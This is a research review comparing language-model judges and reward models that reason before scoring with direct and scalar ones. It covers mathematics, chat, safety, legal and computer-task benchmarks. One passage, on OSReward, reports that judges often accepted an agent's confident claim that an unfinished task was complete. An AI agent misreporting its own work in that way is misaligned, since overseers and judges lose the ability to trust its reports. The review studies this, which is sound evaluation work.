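*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* compares judging with and without thinking in three small Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Each model judged the RewardBench pairs in both orders. Thinking raised average accuracy over the benchmark's four categories by about 10 points at every size. The researchers also tried to improve the non-thinking judges by adding worked examples, a reference answer or a scoring rubric to the prompt. The table gives the results for the largest model, in per cent, with computation relative to direct judging.

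| | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 79.1 | 1.0 |
| Thinking | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 89.7 | 1.8 |
| Direct, seven worked examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 83.6 | 8.2 |
| Direct, reference answer | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 85.3 | 1.4 |
| Direct, rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 84.0 | 1.3 |
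| Three direct verdicts combined | 96.1 | 61.7 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 | 3.0 |

Thinking cut the share of wrong verdicts from 23% to 4% in the "reasoning" category, which consists of mathematics and code. It also removed almost half the errors in Chat Hard, which includes many pairs where a polished answer misses what the user asked for. The model had little room to improve on ordinary chat. Combining three direct verdicts took more computation than thinking and added less than a point, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the improvement.

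Safety was an exception, where a rubric helped far more than thinking did. The safety rubrics described what a good refusal contains and warned against refusing harmless requests. A model can't work out a company's safety policy by thinking harder about two answers. However, the researchers wrote a separate rubric for each part of the benchmark, so a developer who doesn't know in advance which kinds of prompts to expect may gain less from a rubric.

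Thinking also didn't make the smallest model accurate in every category. Its accuracy rose from 52% to 70% on mathematics and code but stayed below 50%, worse than guessing, on Chat Hard and safety. A judge that does worse than guessing is probably being fooled repeatedly by the same kinds of responses.

### The same models on other tests

In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 models with thinking on and off on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and JudgeBench. Thinking improved accuracy most in mathematics and code. On safety and knowledge questions, it helped little and sometimes lowered accuracy.

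In one case, checking the arithmetic changed the judge's verdict. The judge was comparing two solutions to a competition problem that required counting the factors of 7 in the product 1 × 2 × … × 50. Seven of the numbers up to 50 are multiples of 7, and 49 contributes a second factor because it is 7 × 7, so the count is 7 + 1 = 8. Assistant B had miscounted the contribution of 49. With thinking off, the judge chose B because its explanation was more detailed, but with thinking on, it worked out the count, found the mistake and chose A.

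In another case, whether or not it reasoned first, the judge rejected an answer that attributed the colour of Mars to copper oxide instead of iron oxide. The model had already learned the fact, so reasoning only added computation.

On a multiple-choice medical question, the direct judge chose the right answer, but the thinking judge chose a wrong one. It criticised the right answer for not explaining why a 128 Hz tuning fork is better than a 256 Hz one. Zhang and colleagues present this as reasoning that brings in irrelevant considerations. But in the excerpt the judge had also concluded that a different option was correct, which suggests a simpler failure. A judge that solves the question itself will mark down a right answer when its own solution is wrong.

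Thinking first made little difference to accuracy on legal tasks, even though legal work seems to call for careful reasoning. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LEGALREWARDBENCH*, tested five models on 1,331 pairs of answers to Chinese legal tasks, ranging from reciting statutes to drafting indictments. They showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results.

| | Thinking off | Thinking on | Change |
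|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.2% | 86.9% | +0.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.3% | 83.0% | +0.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.0% | 77.8% | +0.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.6% | 75.7% | −0.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.1% | 74.9% | +1.7 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that thinking usually helps, but their evidence is weak. If thinking changed a tenth of the verdicts at random, accuracy would typically move by about 0.9 points, and only Qwen3-4B's accuracy changed by much more. Giving the judge a reference answer helped far more, raising Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 77.8% to 86.1%. Legal questions often depend on the contents of a particular statute, which a judge can't deduce if it doesn't already know them.

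All three studies tested Qwen3-4B. It gained 10.5 points from thinking on RewardBench, 1.7 on the legal pairs, and 4.5 (from 82.0% to 86.5%) in one comparison by Zhang and colleagues. The benefit depends on the test as well as the model. It also depends on what reasoning is compared with. Zhang and colleagues' "non-reasoning" prompt still asked for a short explanation before the verdict, so their experiment compares brief reasons with long ones.

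Estimates of the extra computation vary for a similar reason. In the RewardBench study, thinking took 1.8 times as much computation for this model, but Zhang and colleagues found that it took more than six times as many tokens. Both figures can be right because the judge reads the prompt and two long answers in either mode. That reading counts towards total computation but not towards the number of tokens the judge writes. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, thinking took 19 times as many tokens.

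### Stronger judges gain less

A judge that is already good has fewer errors for reasoning to correct. Sun and colleagues compared settings of the same model in OSReward, their test of judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a computer task.

| | Less thinking | More thinking | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | off | on | +2.8 points |
| Qwen3.5-397B | off | on | +0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | very high | maximum | +0.6 |
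| Claude Opus 4.6 | very high | maximum | +0.4 |

The table lists the judges from weakest to strongest, and the gain shrinks at each step. Sun and colleagues infer that extra thinking mainly makes up for what weak judges lack.

The comparison is uneven, though, because both Claude models were already thinking hard at the lower setting. The table therefore doesn't show how much worse they would be without thinking. The prompt also required every judge to write a brief thought before its verdict, even with thinking off. The benchmark has 1,019 records, so a gain of 0.4 points means about four more correct verdicts.

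GPT-5.5 fits the pattern less well. Its accuracy rose from 89.0% at medium effort to 89.5% at high and 90.4% at very high. The total gain was only 1.4 points, but it removed about 12% of the model's errors, roughly the same share as thinking removed for Qwen3-VL-8B. Whether strong judges "hardly benefit" therefore depends partly on whether one measures the gain in points or as a share of errors removed. Points may matter more to a developer who pays for millions of verdicts, because they show how many verdicts the extra tokens improve.

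### Easy pairs and close ones

The thirteen judges in the main swap test by Feng and colleagues explained themselves before each verdict. In a follow-up, the same judges were prompted to give only a verdict.

On easy pairs, ten of the thirteen judges were less consistent when they didn't explain themselves. On hard pairs, where one model had written all the answers, seven were less consistent without explaining themselves and six were more consistent. Qwen3-30B changed its preference on 41% of hard pairs when it explained itself and on 65% when it didn't. For DeepSeek-V3, the rates were 47% with an explanation and 35% without one.

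Feng and colleagues' results only partly support their suggestion that weak judges need the explanation and strong ones can do without it. GPT-4o-mini was one of the least consistent judges on hard pairs, yet it also improved without an explanation, from 50% to 42%. The results for DeepSeek-R1 are also hard to interpret, because it reasons by default and may still have done so when asked for only a verdict.

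The most surprising result is that nine of the thirteen judges were more consistent on hard mathematics pairs when they gave only a verdict, even though thinking improves accuracy on mathematics more than on almost anything else. This is possibly because six solutions by the same capable model often reach the same result. There may then be no real mistake to find, and a judge that has to explain a preference may settle on a trivial difference. A judge that gives only a verdict can call the pair a tie both times.

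The content of a judge's reasoning matters more than its length. Feng and colleagues had a judge write its criteria once for each question and then apply them to every pair of answers, which cut inconsistent verdicts by 16%. They also tried a debate, in which several copies of a model argue in different roles before they vote. This raised Qwen3-4B's inconsistency on easy pairs from 13% to 33%, despite the additional reasoning. A debate gives the judge many chances to change its standard to suit whichever answer it favours, which fixed criteria prevent.

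### Length, popularity and impressive numbers

If a judge reasons about substance, irrelevant details should influence it less. RewardBench tested this on Qwen3-4B by changing one irrelevant detail at a time. The table gives the share of verdicts that stayed the same after each change.

| Change | Direct | Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the order of the answers | 83.4% | 91.3% |
| Saying that 90% of people prefer one answer | 86.6% | 91.8% |
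| Naming an answer's source, such as "ChatGPT" or "Human Expert" | 91.2% | 93.2% |
| Giving an assistant a demographic identity | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| Adding that an assistant volunteers at an animal shelter | 89.2% | 93.8% |
| Making the worse answer longer | 73.9% | 83.5% |

Thinking reduced the influence of every detail on average, but not in every category. On Chat Hard, naming the source changed slightly more verdicts with thinking on than off. Length remained the strongest distraction, and on Chat Hard a longer wrong answer changed 28% of the thinking judge's verdicts.

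These figures probably overstate how much bias is left, because some verdicts change by chance. When Sun and colleagues reran judges on identical inputs, the verdicts changed about as often as the thinking judge's did after most of the changes above. The comparison between modes has the same problem, because part of the apparent drop in bias with thinking may be a drop in random variation.

A more persistent weakness of the judges in OSReward was their reliance on the agent's account of its own work. In two-thirds of all errors, the judge accepted an unfinished task as finished. Removing the agent's written thoughts and actions changed 23% of verdicts, while changing which screenshots the judges saw changed only 5 to 7%. A confident claim of success can therefore lead a judge to accept a failed task even when it has evidence of the failure.

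In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) studied a related problem outside judging. They showed models a workplace conversation in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as a company's customer retention. One source sometimes supported its figure with impossible statistics. In one version, an analyst who had studied 2,400 customers reported a retention rate of 49%, with a 95% confidence interval from 48.97% to 49.03%. For a sample of that size, the interval should be about 4 percentage points wide, not 0.06.

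They measured the source's influence on the model's estimate like this:

influence = (estimate − others) / (source − others)

"Others" is the average figure from the other sources. A result of 0 means the model ignored the source, and 1 means it adopted the source's figure. In this conversation, the other sources averaged about 82%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its reasoning that the interval was suspiciously narrow, but still settled on 52 to 55%. At 55%, the source's influence was (55 − 82) / (49 − 82), or 0.82.

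Across six models, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. Yet all six models could spot this particular impossible interval almost every time when they reviewed the claim on its own. Sonnet's reasoning questioned it in only 29% of conversations, and in about half of those it endorsed the source anyway. (Whether rationales admit to such influences is a separate matter, which a later section takes up.)

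A prompt that named the exact statistical checks helped some models but also made them distrust valid numbers. Pradhan and Goley conclude that no prompt produced selective doubt. That seems slightly too strong for Claude Opus 4.5, because the checklist reduced the influence of impossible statistics by 0.39 and that of valid ones by only 0.18. Still, the experiment shows that a judge may write a rationale and still reward an answer with a false statistic that it could detect, unless something makes it check the numbers. The experiment had no condition with reasoning switched off, so it doesn't show whether the models would have done worse without it.

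### Reasons before or after the score

Asking a judge to explain itself first changes its instructions and also puts a rationale between the answers and the score. Asking for the explanation after the score separates these effects. An explanation that comes later can't alter the score, so if the score is still more accurate than when no explanation is requested, the change in instructions must be responsible.

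In *A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023), Cheng-Han Chiang and Hung-yi Lee compared ChatGPT's ratings of pieces of text with people's. The ratings agreed better when the prompt asked for an explanation, either before or after the rating, than when it asked for only a number.

Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time when it gives only a score, 73% when it gives a score and then explains it, and 78% when it explains first. Asking for an explanation adds 3 percentage points, and writing the explanation before the score adds another 5. Researchers who compared only the score-only and explain-first prompts would attribute all 8 points to reasoning before scoring.

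An instruction to explain might work like accountability in people, by signalling that the task calls for care. However, Hoffmann and colleagues found no such benefit when people expected to justify their estimates of how poisonous a bug was. The instruction can also make the prompt resemble better examples from the model's training.

The order of output mattered so much for the ChatGPT of 2023 because it had no thinking mode. A current model may think at length before it prints anything. If it does, asking for the score first changes only the order of the visible reply, since the score still follows the thinking. Researchers testing output order therefore have to switch thinking off or use a model without it.

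### Reasoning only when it is likely to help

Since reasoning corrects some verdicts and spoils others, a judge could do better by reasoning only on certain pairs. In the earlier example where reasoning helped, it corrected 12 verdicts and spoiled 5, raising the number of correct verdicts from 80 to 87. If we could predict which pairs would benefit, the judge could reason only on those and get 92 right. It would also use less compute, because it would skip reasoning on most pairs.

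Zhang and colleagues trained a router to make this choice. The router is a small neural network that receives a numerical summary of the prompt and both answers, and switches reasoning on or off. Training looks for the rule that achieves the following:

maximise E[r(z, a)], subject to E[c(z, a)] ≤ C

Here E is an average over the training pairs, z is a prompt with its two answers, and a is the mode that the router chooses. The reward r is 1 if the verdict in that mode is right and 0 if it is wrong. The number of tokens relative to the direct mode is c, and C is the budget. A budget of 3 lets the judge use three times as many tokens on average as it would without reasoning.

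A router can fail when new prompts differ from its training data. In one comparison, thinking took Qwen3-4B 11 times as many tokens on one dataset but only 3 times as many on a set of safety prompts. A router that learned its habits on the safety prompts could easily overspend elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues therefore train for bad cases by giving each example a weight proportional to

exp((r̄ − r)/τ)

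where r̄ is the average reward in the batch and τ sets how strongly bad cases count. In their main benchmark tests τ was 1, so a wrong verdict had e, or about 2.7, times the weight of a right one. They can weight expensive examples more heavily in the same way, but they left that option off in those tests.

The table shows what the router achieved with two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one trained to reason and one not.

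| | Accuracy | Tokens relative to direct judging |
|---|---|---|
| Never reasoning | 67.3% | 1.0 |
| Reasoning on randomly chosen pairs | 75.0% | 2.9 |
| Reasoning where the router chose | 80.9% | 2.9 |
| Always reasoning | 79.9% | 4.1 |

The router used 30% fewer tokens than reasoning every time and was a point more accurate. It also beat random choice by almost 6 points, which shows that it had learned something about which pairs benefit from reasoning. But the two versions of Llama were trained differently, so the router was partly choosing between two judges rather than two modes of one judge.

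Asking the model itself whether it needed to reason saved almost no compute compared with always reasoning, because Qwen3 models answered yes for more than 99% of pairs.

Another approach is to see whether the judge agrees with itself. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reason Only When Needed*, have a model give several quick answers and calculate

consensus = (number of times the most common answer appears) / (number of answers)

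If the consensus among the quick answers is at least 0.8, the model gives the most common one. Otherwise it writes several long rationales, and a small scoring model picks the best. About 58% of the benchmark examples met the threshold and needed no long rationales. This saves less compute than the 58% suggests, because the model has to produce the quick answers every time and several rationales for the remaining examples.

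The test is also easy to pass by luck if there are only a few quick answers. If at least four of five must agree, a judge that chooses between A and B at random will pass with probability 2 × (5 + 1)/32 = 0.375, so it would skip reasoning on more than a third of the pairs where it is only guessing. If at least eight of ten must agree, the probability falls to 0.11, but the quick answers take twice as much compute.

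More quick answers can't solve the other problem, which is that a judge may give the same wrong answer every time. If it always prefers the longer condolence letter, its consensus is 1 and reasoning is never triggered. Zhu and colleagues' reward model has the same weakness because it reconsiders only its uncertain verdicts. A router trained on correct labels can in principle learn which kinds of pair a judge is overconfident about.

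### Effects by type of task

The table collects the effects of reasoning first, or of reasoning more. All sizes except the last are changes in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Task | Effect | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and code | Large gain | +19 to +21 | *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* |
| Chat with misleading answers | Gain, larger for bigger models | +2 to +19 | *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* |
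| Ordinary chat | Gain, smaller for bigger models | +1 to +19 | *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* |
| Safety | Little change | 0 to +4 | *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* |
| Legal answers | Little change | −1 to +2 | Huang and colleagues |
| Success of computer tasks | Small gain, least for the best judges | +0.4 to +3 | Sun and colleagues |
| Close answers from one model | Mixed effect on consistency | 7 judges better, 6 worse | Feng and colleagues |

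The largest gains all come from models with 4 billion parameters or fewer, which are much weaker than the judges a leading developer would use. These gains also come from RewardBench, where many pairs contain a checkable error, so a judge that looks for errors has an advantage. None of these studies includes a benchmark of, for example, condolence letters, which might give a very different result.

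Prompts and token limits can distort the comparison between reasoning and direct judges in either direction. Reasoning looks less useful than it is when the "direct" judge still writes a short explanation, and it can look more useful than it is when some verdicts are missing. In OSReward, the thinking version of Qwen3-VL-8B rejected about 6% of its inputs. Its overall accuracy was 4.6 points higher than the direct version's, but only 2.8 points higher on the records that both versions judged.

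These experiments also use only the verdict that the direct judge prints. Wang and colleagues found that, for single-answer scores, a direct judge often does better when developers take the mean of its score distribution, so comparing printed verdicts may understate its accuracy.

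## Do reward models trained to reason beat those that only score?

Reward models trained to reason are much better than scalar models at judging mathematics and much less likely to favor an answer for its attractive style. On safety, on predicting which answers people prefer, and sometimes on code, scalar models do about as well or better. A scalar model has no thinking to switch on or off, so testing a judge with and without thinking can't show which kind is better. That requires training both kinds on the same examples, which few papers do.

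### Imitating critiques

One way to build an explain-first reward model is to teach it to write critiques and then fit a layer that turns them into scores. *MM-RLHF* (2025), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, describes a model with two output layers, or "heads". The critique head writes a critique c of an answer y to a prompt x. The scoring head then reads all three and outputs a number, r(x, y, c). Training minimises

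total loss = critique loss + scoring loss

The critique loss trains the model to give high probability to critiques based on human annotations, so it learns to write critiques by imitation. The scoring loss trains the other head to give better answers higher scores.

The scoring head learns from reference critiques, but in use it scores from critiques the model writes itself. If the reference critiques are nearly always right when they mention a wrong total, the scoring head learns to rely on such remarks, and will do so even when the model has added up wrongly. The TRACT judge had the same problem when it learned from GPT-4's rationales and then had to score from its own.

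*Critique-Out-Loud Reward Models* (Ankner, Paul and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system that writes a critique before scoring. It was more accurate on RewardBench than standard scalar models, by 4.65 percentage points with a base model of 8 billion parameters and by 5.84 with one of 70 billion. A much more capable model wrote the critiques used in training, so part of the gain may come from that model's knowledge.

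Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques*, tested what critiques add when the reward model doesn't have to write them. They had another language model criticise each answer in 5,000 pairs of chatbot answers, where each pair was labelled with the one a person preferred. They then trained scalar reward models on the same pairs with and without the critiques. The table gives the models' accuracy on the mathematics and code in RewardBench.

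| Starting model | No critiques | Critiques by LLaMA2-7B-Chat | Critiques by GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 54.5% | 43.1% | 75.0% |
| Command 35B | 71.8% | 73.9% | 85.3% |
| Command R 35B, already trained on preferences | 90.3% | 74.5% | 87.1% |

GPT-4's critiques helped the first two models a great deal but slightly lowered the accuracy of the third, which had already learned to judge answers. Critiques from a weak model lowered the third model's accuracy by almost 16 points. A good scalar model can evidently become much less accurate by learning to rely on a poor critic.

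The benefit also shrank as the number of human-labelled pairs grew. With critiques from Command R+, a model with about 100 billion parameters, reward models did clearly better at 5,000 pairs, but at 200,000 pairs the overall scores were about the same with and without critiques. Reward models trained on 5,000 pairs with GPT-4's critiques beat those trained on 200,000 pairs without critiques, so Ye and colleagues estimate that one strong critique is worth about 40 ordinary pairs. But GPT-4 also had to critique every answer in the test, so this result is for a reward model combined with GPT-4.

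Ye and colleagues argue that critiques do more than pass on the critic's knowledge. When Command R+ scored the answers itself, it did far worse on mathematics and code than the reward models that read its critiques. However, it ranked only 6.7% of those answer pairs correctly, while guessing would get 50%. It probably gave both answers the same score most of the time, which would count as an error, so this comparison is a poor measure of its knowledge.

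### Predicting one word after a written check

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, did without a scoring layer. Their model answers the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and the score is the probability of "Yes". For a problem x and a solution y, the two versions of the score are

direct score = p(Yes | x, y)

explain-first score = p(Yes | x, y, J)

where J is a check of the solution that the model has just written. In most of their experiments, Zhang and colleagues averaged the second score over 32 such checks.

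For school mathematics, Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the checks used to train the verifier. The researchers gave Gemini a correct solution to each problem, which made mistakes easier to find, and kept only the checks that reached the right verdict. They then trained the verifier to produce these checks without being given the correct solution.

In one test problem, Carol spends 4 hours writing a song, half as long recording it and 90 minutes editing it. The question is what percentage of the time she spent editing. The total is 7.5 hours, so the answer is 1.5 / 7.5 = 20%. One solution didn't convert the minutes to hours, so it divided 90 by 7.5 and got 12%, which looks like a reasonable percentage. A scalar verifier scored this solution 0.84 out of 1. The explain-first verifier wrote that the editing time should be in hours and scored it 0.25.

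The direct Yes/No verifier was about as good as the scalar one, or slightly better, so replacing a number with a word made little difference. Adding the written check improved the results substantially. This is good evidence that the check itself helps, although the explain-first verifier had also learned from Gemini's explanations of where each solution went wrong, and the other two had not.

The gain over a scalar model is much smaller than the paper's headline figures suggest. Its abstract reports that the share of algebra problems solved, specifically in abstract algebra, rose from 37.9% to 53.5%. The first figure is for a model that makes one attempt at each problem, and the second is for the explain-first verifier choosing the best of 32 attempts. A scalar verifier choosing from the same attempts reached 50.0%, so the written checks account for only 3.5 points of the 15.6-point rise.

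That gain grew with difficulty, from 0.5 points on elementary mathematics to 1.3 on high-school mathematics, 3.1 on college mathematics and 3.5 on abstract algebra. Zhang and colleagues had trained all the verifiers only on grade-school problems, so the harder subjects were also further from the training data.

On competition problems, the explain-first verifier did as well choosing from about 5 attempts as the scalar verifier did choosing from 32. It needed fewer attempts but not necessarily less computation, because it wrote 32 checks for each attempt, or about 160 in total, while the scalar verifier produced 32 single scores. On college mathematics, the explain-first verifier beat the scalar one even with a single check, so averaging doesn't fully explain its advantage.

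### Rewarding rationales that end in the right verdict

Reinforcement learning requires only pairs of answers in which the better one is known, not the good rationales that imitation requires. The judge writes several rationales for the same pair, and training makes the ones that end in the right verdict more likely.

Suppose a judge writes five rationales for the same pair of responses, and three end in the right verdict. If a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.6. The three successful rationales are each 0.4 above the average, so training makes them more likely, while the other two are 0.6 below it and become less likely. Training weights every token in a rationale by the same difference, so a false remark in a successful rationale becomes more likely too. (Some developers also reward the quality of the rationale, which a later section discusses.) If all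 five rationales reach the same verdict, they all earn the same reward and the judge learns nothing from that pair.

In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters in this way on 22,000 artificial pairs of answers. For chat prompts, a model wrote the worse answer by responding to an altered version of the prompt. For mathematics, the worse answer was a solution with the wrong result. In one variant, the judge was rewarded only if it chose correctly whichever answer came first. This raised the share of JudgeBench pairs that the smaller model got right in both orders from 42.0% to 45.4%.

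The larger judge scored 69.6% on Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark that combines human preferences with questions that have checkable answers. The Llama model it started from scored 65.8%, so training added 3.8 points. Whitehouse and colleagues did not train a version of their judge that gives verdicts without thinking, so their experiments can't show how much of that gain came from the rationales.

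Their results table also includes a more even comparison, in which the scalar model scored higher. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a scalar model and an explain-first model, each with 27 billion parameters, and the table lists 237,000 preference pairs for both. The scalar model scored 67.5% on PPE, and the explain-first model, DeepSeek-GRM, scored 62.2%. Using another model to help combine 32 of DeepSeek-GRM's judgments raised its score to 65.2%. DeepSeek-GRM had also trained on more than a million other judging examples, so a shortage of data doesn't explain its lower score.

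*JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used a more detailed reward. The judge scores both answers from 1 to 10. It gets 2 points if it scores the right answer higher and loses 1.5 if not. It gets up to 1 more point for scores close to the reference scores, and another 0.2 if the gap between its scores is at least as large as the reference gap. The 7-billion-parameter judge agreed with human labels 78.3% of the time, compared with 73.6% for the same base model after supervised training on the same data. Without the rewards for closeness and gap size, agreement fell to 75.8%.

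This shows that reinforcement learning can train a better judge than supervised learning does, but neither model compared is a scalar one. The improvement was larger in categories where more of the questions required reasoning, which is evidence that reasoning caused the gain. The relationship was nearly linear, but there were only five categories.

Chen and colleagues also tried a bonus for rationales longer than 120 tokens. The judge's F1 score, which balances false alarms against misses, fell from 75.1 to 71.3, but its agreement with the human labels stayed at 78.3%. They report, based on the F1 drop, that the bonus made the judge worse. Because agreement didn't change, it is safer to conclude only that rewarding length didn't help.

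### What happens without the reasoning steps

In *Think Twice*, Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argue that most reasoning judges write a little about every criterion and examine none properly. Their model works in two turns. In the first, it chooses one to three criteria, such as factual accuracy or safety, and notes possible problems with each answer. In the second, it rereads the answers, focusing on those problems, and gives a verdict.

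The table shows the average accuracy of several reduced versions of the model on RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, a benchmark that covers 49 real-world scenarios.

| | 8 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 82.6% | 84.2% |
| Both turns merged into one | 81.6% | 83.3% |
| Second turn without chosen criteria | 81.3% | 82.5% |
| First turn only | 80.0% | 81.7% |
| No penalty for breaking the format | 82.1% | 83.3% |

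The last row gives the most direct evidence on whether reasoning matters. The full method heavily penalises any output that doesn't follow the two-turn format. When Jiao and colleagues removed the penalty, the models learned to skip the intended reasoning and write very little before the verdict. Accuracy fell by only 0.5 points for the smaller model and 0.9 for the larger one.

Much of what these judges learn may therefore be in their parameters rather than in the text they write. But the paper doesn't report how often the models skipped the reasoning, so this version isn't a true direct judge. Adding a third or fourth turn of reasoning made the larger model less accurate than it was with two.

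### Scoring with a number after reasoning

*Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* has the most carefully matched comparison. All of its models start from the same version of Qwen3-4B, and those that need training use the same 43,201 examples. It tests a scalar model, an explain-first model, and two hybrids. In each hybrid, one copy of Qwen writes a rationale, and a second copy with a scoring layer uses it to produce a score.

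| | New examples from the training datasets | RM-Bench | PPE, checkable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 0.673 | 75.7% | 65.8% |
| Explain-first, prompted only | 0.497 | 77.8% | 67.2% |
| Explain-first, reinforcement learning | 0.588 | 81.3% | 64.0% |
| Hybrid, parts trained for separate goals | 0.706 | 81.7% | 71.9% |
| Hybrid, parts trained for one goal | 0.712 | 82.8% | 72.1% |

The first column gives Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the model ranks every pair of answers correctly and −1 if it gets every pair wrong. If there are no ties, the share of correctly ordered pairs is (1 + tau)/2, so a tau of 0.673 corresponds to about 84% and 0.588 to about 79%.

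The scalar model was clearly better than the explain-first model on the kind of data it had trained on. On two benchmarks that were new to both, the explain-first model led by 5.6 points on RM-Bench and the scalar model led by 1.8 points on PPE. Reinforcement learning made the explain-first model worse on PPE than it was with a prompt alone. The RM-Bench result fits the common view that scalar models pick up superficial patterns in their training data while reasoning carries over to new problems, but the PPE result does not.

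The hybrids did better than either. In the better one, the writer's reward is the log-probability that the scoring model gives to the right ranking. Training maximises

E_J[log p(y | x, J)]

where x is the prompt with its answers, J is the rationale, y is the right ranking and E_J is an average over the rationales that the writer might produce. Suppose that after one rationale the scoring model puts the better answer ahead by 2 points, and after another by only 0.5. The Bradley-Terry formula gives log-probabilities of −0.13 and −0.47, with an average of −0.30. The first rationale is 0.17 above the average and becomes more likely, while the second becomes less likely. A reward for right verdicts would treat them as equally good.

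This shared goal added only 0.2 to 1.1 points on the two benchmarks, and each model comes from a single training run, so the difference could be luck. Letting a scoring layer read the rationale seems to matter more. In a separate comparison, a scoring layer that read the same text as the explain-first model, including the reasoning, ranked answers much better than the model's printed scores did. So when a model that reasons and then prints a score loses to a scalar model, the printed score may be the cause, as it was when judges with sharpened score distributions printed their most likely score.

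The scalar model took one answer at a time as input, while the others took all the candidate answers together, so some of the hybrids' lead may come from comparing answers side by side. Testing a scoring layer that takes in all the answers but no rationale would separate the effect of comparison from the effect of the rationale.

### Other reasons for a reasoning model to win

Reasoning reward models reported to beat scalar ones usually differ from them in more than reasoning, and the starting model alone can make a large difference. *RM-R1* includes two 7-billion-parameter reward models that explain their reasoning before judging. One was built on an ordinary Qwen model and the other on a Qwen model trained to imitate the long reasoning of DeepSeek-R1. On the math portion of RM-Bench, the first was right 67.0% of the time and the second 83.9%. On chat, the first was slightly better, 66.6%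 to 64.0%. Averaged over all of RM-Bench, the model built on ordinary Qwen scored 70.2%, about the same as Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a scalar model of similar size that scored 70.1%.

Training data matters too. Jiao and colleagues retrained their smaller model several times, leaving out one of its four datasets each time. Its score fell by 2.0 points without the general dataset and by 2.3 without the only dataset with safety examples, almost as much as it fell without the second turn of reasoning. But their main results compare their judges with published scalar models that other developers had trained on different data.

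Averaging several judgments can also make a reasoning model look better, especially if it scores one answer at a time. The pointwise version of Whitehouse and colleagues' larger judge scored 57.8% on PPE with one rationale per answer and 70.0% when its scores were averaged over 32. For the pairwise version, using 32 rationales raised accuracy only from 69.6% to 70.4%. The pointwise judge probably gained more mainly because averaging breaks most ties. With one rationale per answer, it gave both answers the same score on 13.7% of the checkable pairs. A scalar model rarely produces ties because it outputs a precise number.

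Reasoning also makes judgments slower. Jiao and colleagues measured 0.015 seconds per judgment for a scalar model with 7 billion parameters, 0.25 seconds for one with 70 billion, and 9.5 seconds for their own reasoning model with 8 billion. They argue that a training system can hide much of this delay by computing scores while other work continues, but the developer still has to pay for the computation.

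The table shows what each comparison kept the same.

| Comparison | Starting model | Preference data | Computation per judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | Same | Same, plus critiques from another model | Different |
| Zhang and colleagues | Same | Same, plus written checks | Different |
| DeepSeek's two models | Same size | Same number of pairs | Different |
| *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces* | Same | Same | Different |
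| Jiao and colleagues against published scalar models | Different | Different | Different |

None of these comparisons gave the scalar model as much computation as the reasoning model, for example by averaging the scores of many separately trained scalar models. A developer with a fixed budget therefore can't use them to choose between the two kinds.

### Where the difference is largest

The matched models built on Qwen3-4B also give the best evidence on which tasks benefit from reasoning. In this table, the explain-first model is the one trained by reinforcement learning, and the hybrid is the one whose parts are trained toward the same goal.

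| | Scalar | Explain-first | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (RM-Bench) | 71.1% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| Mathematics (PPE) | 76.1% | 85.6% | 92.7% |
| Code (RM-Bench) | 65.0% | 66.4% | 66.8% |
| Code (PPE) | 59.5% | 50.0% | 61.6% |
| Chat (RM-Bench) | 71.9% | 75.0% | 78.5% |
| Safety (RM-Bench) | 94.8% | 93.1% | 95.1% |
| Following exact instructions (PPE) | 64.1% | 52.3% | 55.4% |

Reasoning helps with mathematics on both benchmarks, but hardly at all with code. The code result is surprising, since thinking made small prompted judges much better at both the mathematics and code in RewardBench. Even more surprisingly, the scalar model won by 12 points at judging whether answers follow exact instructions, though a written check should make it easier to tell whether an answer has exactly five examples. Perhaps a model with 4 billion parameters makes too many mistakes when it counts in writing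 or traces a program.

Larger reasoning models do better on these tasks. Jiao and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model reached 79.8% on the code in RM-Bench, while no scalar model in their comparison exceeded 60%. But their model had also trained on a dataset of code pairs. On PPE, Whitehouse and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter judge scored 67.3% on exact instructions, compared with 66.0% for DeepSeek's scalar model. The scalar model did better on code, 68.8% to 66.0%.

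Reasoning also helps when a bad answer looks good. RM-Bench has easy pairs, where style gives the worse answer no advantage, and hard pairs, where the worse answer is longer or better formatted. The matched scalar and explain-first models scored 86.7% and 86.2% on the easy pairs, but 61.6% and 75.9% on the hard ones. INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B had the highest RM-Bench average of the scalar models in Jiao and colleagues' comparison, but it fell from 91.8% on easy pairs to 44.8% on hard ones, which is worse than guessing.

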